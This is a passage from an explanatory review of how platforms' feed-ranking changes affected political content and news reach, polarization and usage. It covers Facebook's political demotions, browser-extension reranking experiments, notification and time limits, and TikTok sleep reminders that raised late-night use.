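The emergency changes seem to have worked while they lasted. Bagchi and colleagues found a clear drop in the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources, though they couldn't tell how much each measure contributed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.3 million Americans' web browsing in which daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the November change. But the publishers' monthly traffic changed little, so a few weeks of lower visibility apparently did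 them little lasting damage.

Facebook had more trouble with groups. It promised Congress it would stop recommending political groups before the election, but The Markup, a news organization that monitored real users' feeds, found that it was still recommending them after December. Part of the problem was deciding which groups were political. Jackson explains in Tech Policy Press that many neighborhood groups turned to politics during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Facebook also struggled to classify groups less than two weeks old, which included many of the "Stop the Steal" groups that disputed the election result. It therefore stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old.

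This rule delayed many harmless groups, but Facebook could apply it without judging their politics, and apparently never withdrew it. Facebook did drop some other restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they greatly reduced group growth relative to the harm they prevented.

### Turning down politics

On 27 January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that users didn't want "politics and fighting to take over their experience" (Social Media Today). In February, Facebook began testing ways to show less politics, and it expanded the tests in August.

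In the first big change, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the scores of political and health posts, and gave more weight to whether users would consider the posts worth their time. In the earlier example using X's weights, ignoring the predicted reply would lower the political jibe's score from 0.163 to −0.087, far below the photograph's.

*The Wall Street Journal* described the change in January 2023, using internal documents. According to its report, which Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes at length, staff called the approach "defensible" because Facebook wasn't censoring opinions or relying on an imprecise classifier to find bad posts. But Facebook still had to decide which posts were political, and in 2021 some observers told *Columbia Journalism Review* that the company wasn't good at this.

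People used Facebook less after the change, but Techdirt reports that the company thought it was worth the drop in use. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board went further and chose the most drastic of several options, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. According to the opening paragraphs of the *Journal*'s article, reproduced by Election Law Blog, they did so because they were frustrated with endless accusations of bias and censorship.

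The stronger demotion reduced the amount of politics people saw, but it also reduced views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality, including CNN and Fox News, by more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation also rose. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, possibly because appeals about illness or disasters also touched on sensitive topics. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that engagement with traditional outlets fell by 40–60% and that engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, though the passages it quotes from the *Journal* say only that views of the less trustworthy outlets fell by less.

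A demotion aimed at a topic can easily have this effect. Suppose a feed contains 70 political stories from established outlets and 10 misleading posts, all with equal views, and Facebook halves the views of everything it recognizes as political. It recognizes 90% of the established stories, because they are about elections and legislation, but only half of the misleading posts, which may be about a miracle cure or a celebrity. The established stories now get as many views as 38.5 posts did before, and the misleading posts as many as 7.5 did. Views of misleading posts have fallen by a quarter, but their share of the two groups' combined views has risen from 12.5% to 16.3%.

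Facebook's own research suggested that it had chosen the wrong target. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much political content as they already saw, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. About 60% of American users thought Facebook had a bad effect on politics, and that figure didn't change. Techdirt suggests that the company might have done better if it had been more open, since few people knew how much it had changed. That may be part of the explanation, but people's opinions of Facebook also depended on years of news coverage, which no change to the feed could undo quickly.

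An internal analysis concluded that Facebook could seem less political by demoting political and community posts, but only at a "high and inefficient cost". Zuckerberg had stopped the strongest version of the demotion by the end of June 2022, before a planned expansion beyond the United States and Canada. A Meta spokeswoman said the company had tested various approaches and settled on changes that reduced politics while giving people the experiences they wanted.

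Political posts then made up less than 3% of views in the feed, down from 6% around the 2020 election. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because people talk about politics more during a presidential election.

### News pages from 2021 to 2025

Dropping the strongest version didn't restore the audience for news. Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organizations between January 2016 and February 2025. They used reactions, such as likes, as a stand-in for views, which outsiders can't normally see. They looked for dates when the pattern of reactions changed, then estimated the average number of reactions to a typical post in each period. The table gives some of their estimates.

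| Period | Reactions per news post | Events around the start of the period or during it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 – April 2020 | 1,551 | Facebook favors friends over pages |
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 | Presidential election |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 | Facebook expands its tests of showing less politics |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 | Facebook applies the reduction worldwide |
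| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 | Facebook stops showing several political posts in a row and bans news in Canada |
| April – December 2024 | 633 | Presidential election |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,193 | Meta ends the reduction |

Reactions to the news organizations' posts fell by 78% from the period around the 2020 election to the lowest point. The organizations didn't post less, and visits to a sample of their websites stayed fairly stable. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78% over roughly the same time. It is therefore unlikely that people had simply lost interest in Facebook or in news.

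The 78% fall is partly due to its starting point, near an election, when interest in news is higher. Measured from the 2018–2020 average, the fall is about 66%. The comparison also assumes that reactions to news and to brands would have followed similar trends without the algorithm changes. Their trends were reasonably similar before 2021, but 21 large brands are a small and unusual comparison group. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain without the algorithm changes.

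The *Journal*'s documents from Facebook described a larger fall for high-quality publishers, but Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets lost most. Those outlets had received the most reactions around elections, and they lost so many after 2021 that all the outlets in the data ended up at similar levels.

The documents cover views during a test that ended in mid-2022, while the later study covers reactions over several years, and the two used different ratings of quality. The 40 national outlets also exclude the small pages and individual users who spread much of the misinformation on Facebook. The demotion may therefore have hurt well-known low-quality outlets while giving less familiar sources a larger share of the remaining political views.

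On 7 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would stop demoting political content. Platformer reported that Meta had also switched off the system that kept misinformation from spreading in the United States. Average reactions to news posts rose by 88% but remained well below their 2021 level. The increase went to low- and medium-quality outlets, not the highest-quality ones.

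Meta's decision may not explain all of this. The best estimate for the start of the rise is 9 December, four weeks before the announcement, although the margin of error extends to 12 January. The data end only five weeks after the announcement, and those weeks included the inauguration. According to Sherwood News, the *New York Post* had already risen from 13th to 9th between the third and fourth quarters of 2024 among the sites most often linked on Facebook. Some of the biggest stories weren't political, including *The New York Times*' most successful story since the election, a review of a war film with 1.7 million interactions. Facebook may have been showing more news of every kind.

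### Who decided what counted as harm

A few executives made the most important decisions about demoting political content, and some of them weighed which publishers would be hurt. In late 2017 Facebook planned to reduce political news, and its policy executives worried about the effect on right-wing sites such as the Daily Wire. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020), engineers redesigned the change so that left-leaning sites, including Mother Jones itself, were hurt more than originally planned. Zuckerberg approved the redesign. Facebook replied that it hadn't intended to affect individual publishers, but that doesn't rule out an intention to balance the effects on left and right.

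Similar disputes arose in 2020. Facebook's staff had built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke a flood of hateful comments. Roose and colleagues report that Facebook limited it to groups after the policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Policy executives also blocked a plan to notify people who had interacted with false news, fearing that the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites.

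Rosen denied that politics was the reason in either case. He said the notices had been less effective than Facebook hoped. He also said the hate-bait classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could get a page demoted by filling it with abuse. Any demotion triggered by other people's behavior has this weakness. But people could also fill groups with abuse, and Facebook did use the classifier there, so the weakness doesn't fully explain why the company treated pages differently.

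If the policy team's forecast was right, a neutral rule would still have affected one side more, because that side posted more of what the rule covered. The company then had to choose between applying the same rule to everyone and affecting both sides similarly, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't have settled that choice.

Cunningham describes how such pressures lead companies to avoid openly judging sensitive content. To reduce it, they demote something that tends to accompany it, such as a particular pattern of sharing. They could reduce it more efficiently by using that pattern as one input to a classifier and demoting the posts the classifier identifies. In 2020 Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to talk only about what users preferred. Removing predicted comments from the ranking of political posts fits the same approach.

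YouTube has been more willing than Facebook to judge content openly. Its guidelines for evaluators are public, so creators can read the standard, although the company still decides how strongly to apply it. Facebook kept its publisher scores secret and could change how much they counted. In August 2022 Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic integrity team, noticed that Meta's plans for that year's midterm elections didn't mention temporary ranking changes. He called this a "big step backwards from 2020" and argued that such changes mattered much more than any single rule about what people may post.

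## Rankings redesigned by outside researchers

In nearly all the tests described so far, a platform chose the ranking and controlled what the public learned about the results. Academics have avoided this by paying participants to install a browser extension, a small program that changes web pages as they load, and using it to rearrange the posts a platform sends. This lets them test objectives that no platform has adopted, such as reducing hostility between political parties.

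### How an extension reorders a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind. When a volunteer opens X in a desktop browser, a browser extension intercepts the list of posts before they appear. It sends the text of the first 50 to the researchers' server, where language models score each post. The server sends back a new list, which the browser displays as if it had come from X.

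The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order. The server always took half a second to reply, so both groups had the same delay. The researchers phased in the delay over two weeks so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't lead people to uninstall the extension.

An extension can't fully replace a platform's ranking. The platform still picks the 50 posts from a pool of thousands, mostly by predicted engagement, and the researchers can add only posts they have collected themselves. But the order of a short list still affects what people choose to read. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's "popular" page with the same posts in different positions. The odds that someone would choose to read a post were about 40% lower when it was in sixth to tenth place than when it was at the top. Participants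 rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, and position didn't affect how they rated a post's quality.

### Demoting or hiding hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. They tested whether this changed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four of them.

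The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. It then pushed polarizing posts far down the feed in one experiment, which 727 people completed, and added more of them in another, which 529 completed. Each experiment had its own control group.

Demoting polarizing posts cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and people rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding polarizing posts raised exposure by 23% and made the ratings 2.5 degrees colder. The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), also reports a shift of about two degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when their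 feeds had fewer of these posts, but not in a survey after the study ended.

The two effects are similar in size even though demotion changed exposure far more than insertion did. Polarizing posts made up 10.6% of the feed beforehand, so demotion removed almost 10 of every 100 posts, while insertion added only about 2.5. The inserted posts may have been especially provocative, or the similarity may be chance, since the margin of error for demotion runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and the one for insertion is slightly wider.

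It is also unclear whether the demotion reduced use of X. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. But people liked 4.15% of posts with the demotion and 4.96% without it, and a sample of this size could miss a real drop of that kind. The demotion may have slightly reduced engagement, though the polarizing posts had attracted no more engagement than other political posts.

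Engagement fell more clearly in an experiment that hid toxic posts completely. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which ran for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It had 742 participants, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. People with the filter spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads, and their own posts became less toxic.

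Cunningham doubts the size of the effect. He cites the study's estimate that filtering out the most toxic 7% of posts on Facebook reduced the content people consumed there by 20%. If people had read everything else as usual, consumption would have fallen by 7%, so each hidden post apparently led people to skip almost two others. He also finds the pattern of effects over time very weak, and he found it hard to follow the researchers' arguments that the result didn't come from different kinds of people dropping out of the two groups.

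Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues have revised the paper several times, most recently in May 2026. In a 2025 version, they still report lower engagement and add survey-experiment evidence that toxicity makes people curious. Someone who sees an insult may open the thread to find out what caused it, which could explain why hiding one post reduces views of others. But the question about who dropped out remains. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since Facebook also lost sessions when it strongly demoted posts that users would call bad for the world.

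The drop in engagement also doesn't necessarily mean users were worse off. The survey experiment suggested that what engages people can differ from what is good for them, for example when they open an unpleasant thread out of curiosity and regret it.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Another approach is to let users decide which posts are good. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* used a browser extension to collect tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It took the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower.

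For each user, the researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user had rated highest. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's ranking produced. Platforms have to predict most survey answers, but the simulation had a real answer for every tweet, so its results are roughly the best such a ranking could achieve with those 20.

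But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility toward the user's own party, but about as much as before toward the other party. Users felt no better about the other party after reading its tweets than after reading the ones Twitter chose. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing people less of what their opponents think.

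A small change to the simulation avoided much of this problem. Users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets had the same score, and the first version chose among these at random. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other party, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't show users more tweets from their own side. A platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including more civil ones from the other side. But nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed on Twitter longer or come back more often.

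### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested several objectives on real feeds at the same time. They held a competition for new rankings, chose three of the entries and added two of their own:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion, respect or careful reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but also moved items down for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
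- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

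The first two used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for testing them. They moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50.

The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people. The table shows effects relative to the control group. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. "Experience" combines answers about whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. The last three columns show the change in active minutes a day.

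| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
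| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Together, the rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. The average gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarization. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general, which suggests that this cooling was not part of a general disillusionment.

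Only two rankings individually had significant effects on polarization. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic seems the more attractive of the two because it didn't significantly worsen people's experiences. Add News did, and it didn't improve their knowledge of the news. The differences between the rankings are uncertain, though. The researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the version that demoted toxic posts from the one that only promoted constructive ones.

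Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization, but this is weak evidence against the idea behind it, because it used a language model's guesses about what each side would value, and the researchers didn't systematically check those guesses. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts, instead relies on agreement among real people who usually disagree.

The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely.

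The evidence that experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, and testing that many makes a false positive more likely. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by ten, the decline in experiences would still be significant, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. Still, the reduction in polarization was probably real, though small, because all five rankings moved it in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues also found that a less hostile feed made people slightly warmer toward the other party.

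### Do platforms already have the best trade-off?

Under the outsiders' rankings, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit but rose by about 11% on X. If X had already ranked its feed to maximize time spent, any change by outsiders should have reduced it. People also liked, shared and commented more on X, so they weren't just scrolling longer in search of something interesting. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform has to give up some business to do more social good.

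The increase on X is less general than the combined figure suggests. That figure is identical to the result for the two bridging rankings alone, and the combined results for Facebook and Reddit are nearly identical to the bridging results on those platforms. A simple average of all five rankings would give an increase on X of only 0.13 minutes a day. The later rankings probably had almost no influence on the combined estimate because the bridging rankings started about a month earlier and the statistical model aligned the control group with that start.

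Some of the extra time on X may also have come from Facebook, because the extension changed all three sites at once. Time on Facebook hardly fell among participants who hadn't used X before the changes began, as you'd expect if the changes led some people to move from Facebook to X. Total time on the three sites fell by about 2%, a result of borderline statistical significance. X might therefore gain less if it were the only site to adopt such a ranking.

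Platforms also care about other outcomes more than time spent in a desktop browser. The experiment didn't measure revenue, and people reported slightly worse experiences, which could eventually hurt retention. Still, the results show that a ranking designed for another purpose need not reduce use by much, and that X probably could have been getting more desktop time.

### Would the effects be larger across a whole platform?

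Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, partly because the extension didn't work on phones. Participants spent an average of about nine minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. The extension probably left most of what they saw unchanged.

Users also affect one another. In a small test, everyone else's engagement still helps decide which 50 posts reach the extension. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied this process with a simulated news site in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). People with extreme views were more likely to "highlight" the articles they read, which is similar to sharing them. When the ranking rewarded highlights, those articles rose and people with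 more moderate views read them too. In an experiment with hundreds of people, participants read more extreme articles under a personalized ranking of this kind than under a neutral one. Changing the ranking for everyone could break this cycle, though the study measured what people read and not how they felt about each other.

The third reason is that creators would start writing for the new ranking. If it rewards constructive posts, journalists and politicians may write more of them. This might be the weakest reason, because creators can learn to imitate what a classifier rewards. A writer who knows that personal stories and polite questions raise a post's score can add them to an attack on the other party. Some publishers and political parties responded to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking by provoking arguments.

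More exposure to a better feed may also bring diminishing returns. A week of demotion on X made people about two degrees warmer toward the other party, while months of the other rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by only 1.5 degrees. The two studies changed and measured different things, but their results don't suggest that the effect grows over time. Meta's 2020 experiments, which ran inside the platforms, found no effect on polarization, although they tested different changes.

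Both extension studies also took place around a presidential election. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, and about a third of what participants saw was political. On Facebook, politics made up less than 3% of views by 2022, which leaves much less hostility to remove.

Stray and colleagues argue that the effects they found should last because users typically adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But the three rankings that added posts didn't start on Facebook until 21 October, less than three months before the final survey. Results can also change over a longer test, as they did in Facebook's two-year test of a ranking with fewer quality terms.

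The volunteers weren't typical users either. They had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but the results may not apply to people who would never install such a program.

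A version for phones would reach more typical users and cover more of what they see. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that this is technically harder but that his team is exploring it.

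## Limits on notifications, time and repeated exposure

The outside researchers changed what the ranking selected for. A platform can also keep the same ranking objective and limit how much the ranking delivers, by sending fewer notifications, interrupting long sessions or restricting repeats of the same kind of video. How well these limits work depends on whether users can dismiss them and on what the ranking algorithm learns from users' responses.

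### Sending fewer notifications

Notifications have a ranking algorithm of their own. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook scores each unsent notification by its type, its similarity to other items and how well it matches what the user tends to interact with. It then decides whether to show the notification in the app and, separately, whether to push it to the user's phone.

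Instagram used to decide who should get its daily digest of stories by predicting who would click. Meta (2022) explains that this raised the click rate, but that many digests went to very active users who would have seen the same stories anyway. InfoQ (2022) describes the measure that Meta's engineers used instead:

added value = probability of being active if sent − probability of being active if not sent

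The numbers in this example are invented.

| User | Chance of a click | Active if sent | Active if not sent | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily user | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Occasional user | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

A system that predicts clicks would send a notification to a daily user rather than an occasional one, even when it is eight times as likely to bring back the occasional user. Instagram can't observe what the same person would do both with and without a notification, so its engineers randomly sent or dropped each one and trained a neural network on the results. Instagram could then send only the notifications expected to make the most difference. Meta found that it could send far fewer without reducing engagement.

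This spares people many pointless interruptions, but it reduces the platform's influence much less than it reduces the number of notifications. In the example, dropping the daily user's notification halves the number sent but removes only a ninth of the added activity. The remaining notifications go to the people whose behavior they change most, and these may include someone trying to use Instagram less.

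A platform can also misjudge a notification's added value by measuring it over too short a period. Facebook can push notifications only to people who have enabled them, and an annoyed user can turn them all off. Suppose an extra notification adds 0.02 visits today, but has a one in a thousand chance of making the user turn off notifications that bring in 0.1 visits a day. The expected loss is 0.0001 visits a day, so it would take 200 days to cancel the gain. In a two-week test, the loss would offset at most 7% of the gain, and sending fewer notifications would look like a mistake.

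The Massachusetts Attorney General sued TikTok in 2024. According to the complaint, TikTok internally described muting teenagers' notifications at night as an "obvious low effort, high impact investment" but took nearly a year and a half to do it.

### A time limit that users can dismiss

In March 2023 TikTok introduced what it called a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. After an hour, the app asks whether they are ready to close it and gives them a passcode, 1234, to continue. After they enter it, they see no more prompts that day. TikTok considered making users create their own code, but decided this would cause too much "friction".

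Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) reports that teenagers' average time on the app fell 1.4% in TikTok's test, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The figures come from Kentucky's complaint, in which the state's lawyers failed to redact them properly. Massachusetts blacked out the results in its own complaint. The Associated Press also saw the Kentucky complaint and gives the same figures in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

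The effect was probably small even among the teenagers who saw the prompt. As an invented example that roughly matches the reported average, 60% of teenagers might pass the hour on a given day and stay for another 95 minutes on average, while the rest spend 39 minutes on the app. An overall fall of 1.5 minutes would then be a fall of 2.5 minutes for each teenager who saw the prompt. This would happen if about one in 38 of them closed the app for the rest of the day and the others ignored the prompt.

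TikTok doesn't seem to have wanted a much larger effect. According to ABC News, Kentucky alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. Its first measure of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Based on the figures above, a limit that stopped everyone at 60 minutes would have cut average use by about half, five times the 10% threshold. TikTok could therefore stay within that threshold only if most teenagers kept watching past 60 minutes.

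Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The states chose which documents to quote, so the company's motives may have been more mixed than they appear in the complaint. But more context is unlikely to change the size of the measured effect.

TikTok also decided against a mandatory 15-minute break. Its Chinese sister app, Douyin, has stricter rules. It limits some minors to 40 minutes a day, blocks them at certain hours, and can make people who have watched for too long wait five seconds between videos. According to TikTok documents quoted by the Massachusetts Attorney General, these rules help teenagers and excessive users "control extreme usage". This suggests that stricter limits work better than a prompt, but without figures it is hard to tell how much better, or how many minors moved to another app.

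### Limiting repetition

YouTube and a committee of outside advisers on young people identified several kinds of videos that may be harmless to watch once but harmful to watch repeatedly. They include videos that compare people's physical features, idealize certain body weights or fitness levels, or show intimidation and fights without physical contact. In November 2023 YouTube began limiting repeated recommendations of these videos to teenagers in the United States. Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* reports that YouTube later applied the limits to teenagers worldwide and expanded the safeguards.

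An ordinary demotion lowers a video's score for everyone, while a limit on repetition depends on what each person has already seen. Suppose ten teenagers watch videos that compare bodies. One sees ten in an evening and the other nine see two each. Suppose the harm to each teenager grows with the square of the number seen, so ten videos do 100 times as much harm as one. A demotion that halves everyone's views removes 14 of the 28 views and 75% of the harm. A cap of three per person removes only seven views, all from the heaviest viewer, and 67% of the harm.

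If each video did the same harm regardless of how many a person had already seen, the cap would remove only 25% of the harm, while the demotion would remove 50%. So a cap on repetition is efficient only if repetition itself does the damage. There seems to be no public measurement of whether YouTube's limit has helped teenagers. Its effect also depends on how well YouTube defines each category, because a teenager who reaches the limit may next see a diet video that falls just outside the category.

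Instagram has a similar rule for notifications, though it is meant to make them less monotonous. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) gives the example of someone who likes both reels and stories but has recently tapped more on stories. The old system sent that person only story notifications, while the new one weighs predicted engagement against variety.

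Platforms can also base the limit on the most exposed users. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommendation system by Singh and colleagues that seeks positive feedback while limiting cumulative exposure to health risks. It uses a measure called conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If 95 of 100 users see two risky items each and five see 40 each, the average for everyone is 3.9, but the average for the most exposed 5% is 40. Removing all risky items for the 95 users could nearly halve the overall average, but the average for the most exposed 5% would fall only if the platform reduced what those five users see.

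Limits on exposure may also change what people want to see later. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) simulated users whose interests shift in response to recommendations. Starting from real movie data, they found rankings that got more clicks and caused less harm than those produced by the comparison methods. If real tastes shift in the same way, showing people less harmful material now could reduce their demand for it later, and a limit would reduce engagement less than a short test suggests. The simulation can't show how quickly real tastes change.

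### How sleep reminders increased late-night use

TikTok also sends users videos that encourage them to take a break. According to documents quoted in the Massachusetts complaint, TikTok found in its research that these looked too much like ordinary TikTok videos and were easy to skip. The celebrity sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied appeared in the feed in much the same way and raised late-night use by 14.75%.

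The Chinese platform that ran the campaign has more than 400 million daily users. It asked 28 celebrities to record the reminders, most of which were under 30 seconds long. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the scores of these videos late at night for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed, so it added at most one video per person, on a platform where people typically see about 400 a day.

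Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder. So did 2% of the second group, because a reminder could reach the feed without a boost. The table shows the estimated effect on everyone in the first group, including the majority who never received a reminder. These weekly estimates differ slightly from the daily estimates used for the 14.75% figure.

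| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

Luo and colleagues explain the lasting increase with a model in which the algorithm has an estimate of how much a user likes celebrity videos. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm shows few of them and gets little evidence that it is wrong. After each period it calculates

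new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × latest evidence

where ω is larger when the evidence is more informative. Updating is costly, so the algorithm changes the feed only if the new estimate is far enough from the old one.

Suppose a user would like 10% of the feed to be celebrity videos, but the algorithm estimates 2% and ignores changes smaller than two percentage points. Ordinary use gives weak evidence (ω = 0.1), so the estimate would rise by only 0.8 points and the feed would not change. The campaign shows the user something the algorithm would normally have left out, and the user's response gives stronger evidence (ω = 0.5). The estimate then rises by four points to 6%, and the feed suits the user better even after the campaign ends.

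### Novelty, persuasion or learning?

The increase is well established, because the platform assigned users at random and the two groups had behaved alike the week before. The cause is less certain. Novelty might explain why people watched a surprising video from a celebrity, but one short clip is unlikely to still seem new eight weeks later.

The reminders didn't persuade people in general to go to bed. They may have persuaded a few, since late-night use fell by about 2% among people who hadn't used the app at night the week before. That drop could be chance. The videos might instead have made late-night viewing seem more appealing. Luo and colleagues would expect that effect to fade as people forgot the message, and it wouldn't by itself explain why the recommendations changed.

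The recommendations changed, with games videos taking up a share of the feed about 4% larger than in the comparison group, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. Categories popular with people who watched a lot of celebrity videos generally gained the most share, while books, cars and farming lost share. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't control, stayed the same, so it is less likely that the reminders simply made people fonder of the whole platform.

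Luo and colleagues also found that people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been especially large for celebrity-related videos. The researchers infer that the algorithm got better at choosing videos within each category.

Some of the evidence fits their explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the shares of games or anime. If the algorithm had mainly learned that people wanted celebrities, that category should have gained more. The model also predicts the largest changes among people who had already seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too uncertain to give the model much support.

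The time of day could also explain some of the change in the feed. The algorithm takes it into account when scoring videos, and the users who got the boost spent more time on the app at night, when the algorithm may normally recommend more games and anime. Comparing what the two groups saw at the same hour would help to settle this.

The largest increase also came during the campaign, but in the formal model the algorithm updates only afterwards. The model therefore attributes the increase during the campaign to the boosted videos, of which each person had at most one. If the boost affected only the people who received a reminder because of it, that one video nearly doubled their late-night use. The algorithm may instead have updated within days, which would fit the early change in the feed, but then the model leaves out an important part of what happened.

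Learning by the algorithm still explains the lasting increase better than novelty or persuasion does, and it probably accounts for at least part of it. The platform could test this by showing reminders to two random groups and excluding one group's responses from the training data. If the explanation is right, that group's increase should largely disappear once the campaign ends. The platform could also ask people how they slept, since Luo and colleagues did not measure welfare.

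### Limits the algorithm can't learn around

The sleep reminders competed with other videos for a place in the feed, so people's reactions to them could become training data like any others. A cap on notifications, by contrast, applies after the algorithm has scored them. If the maximum is three, the algorithm can learn to choose more effective ones, but it can't send a fourth, however high that one scores.

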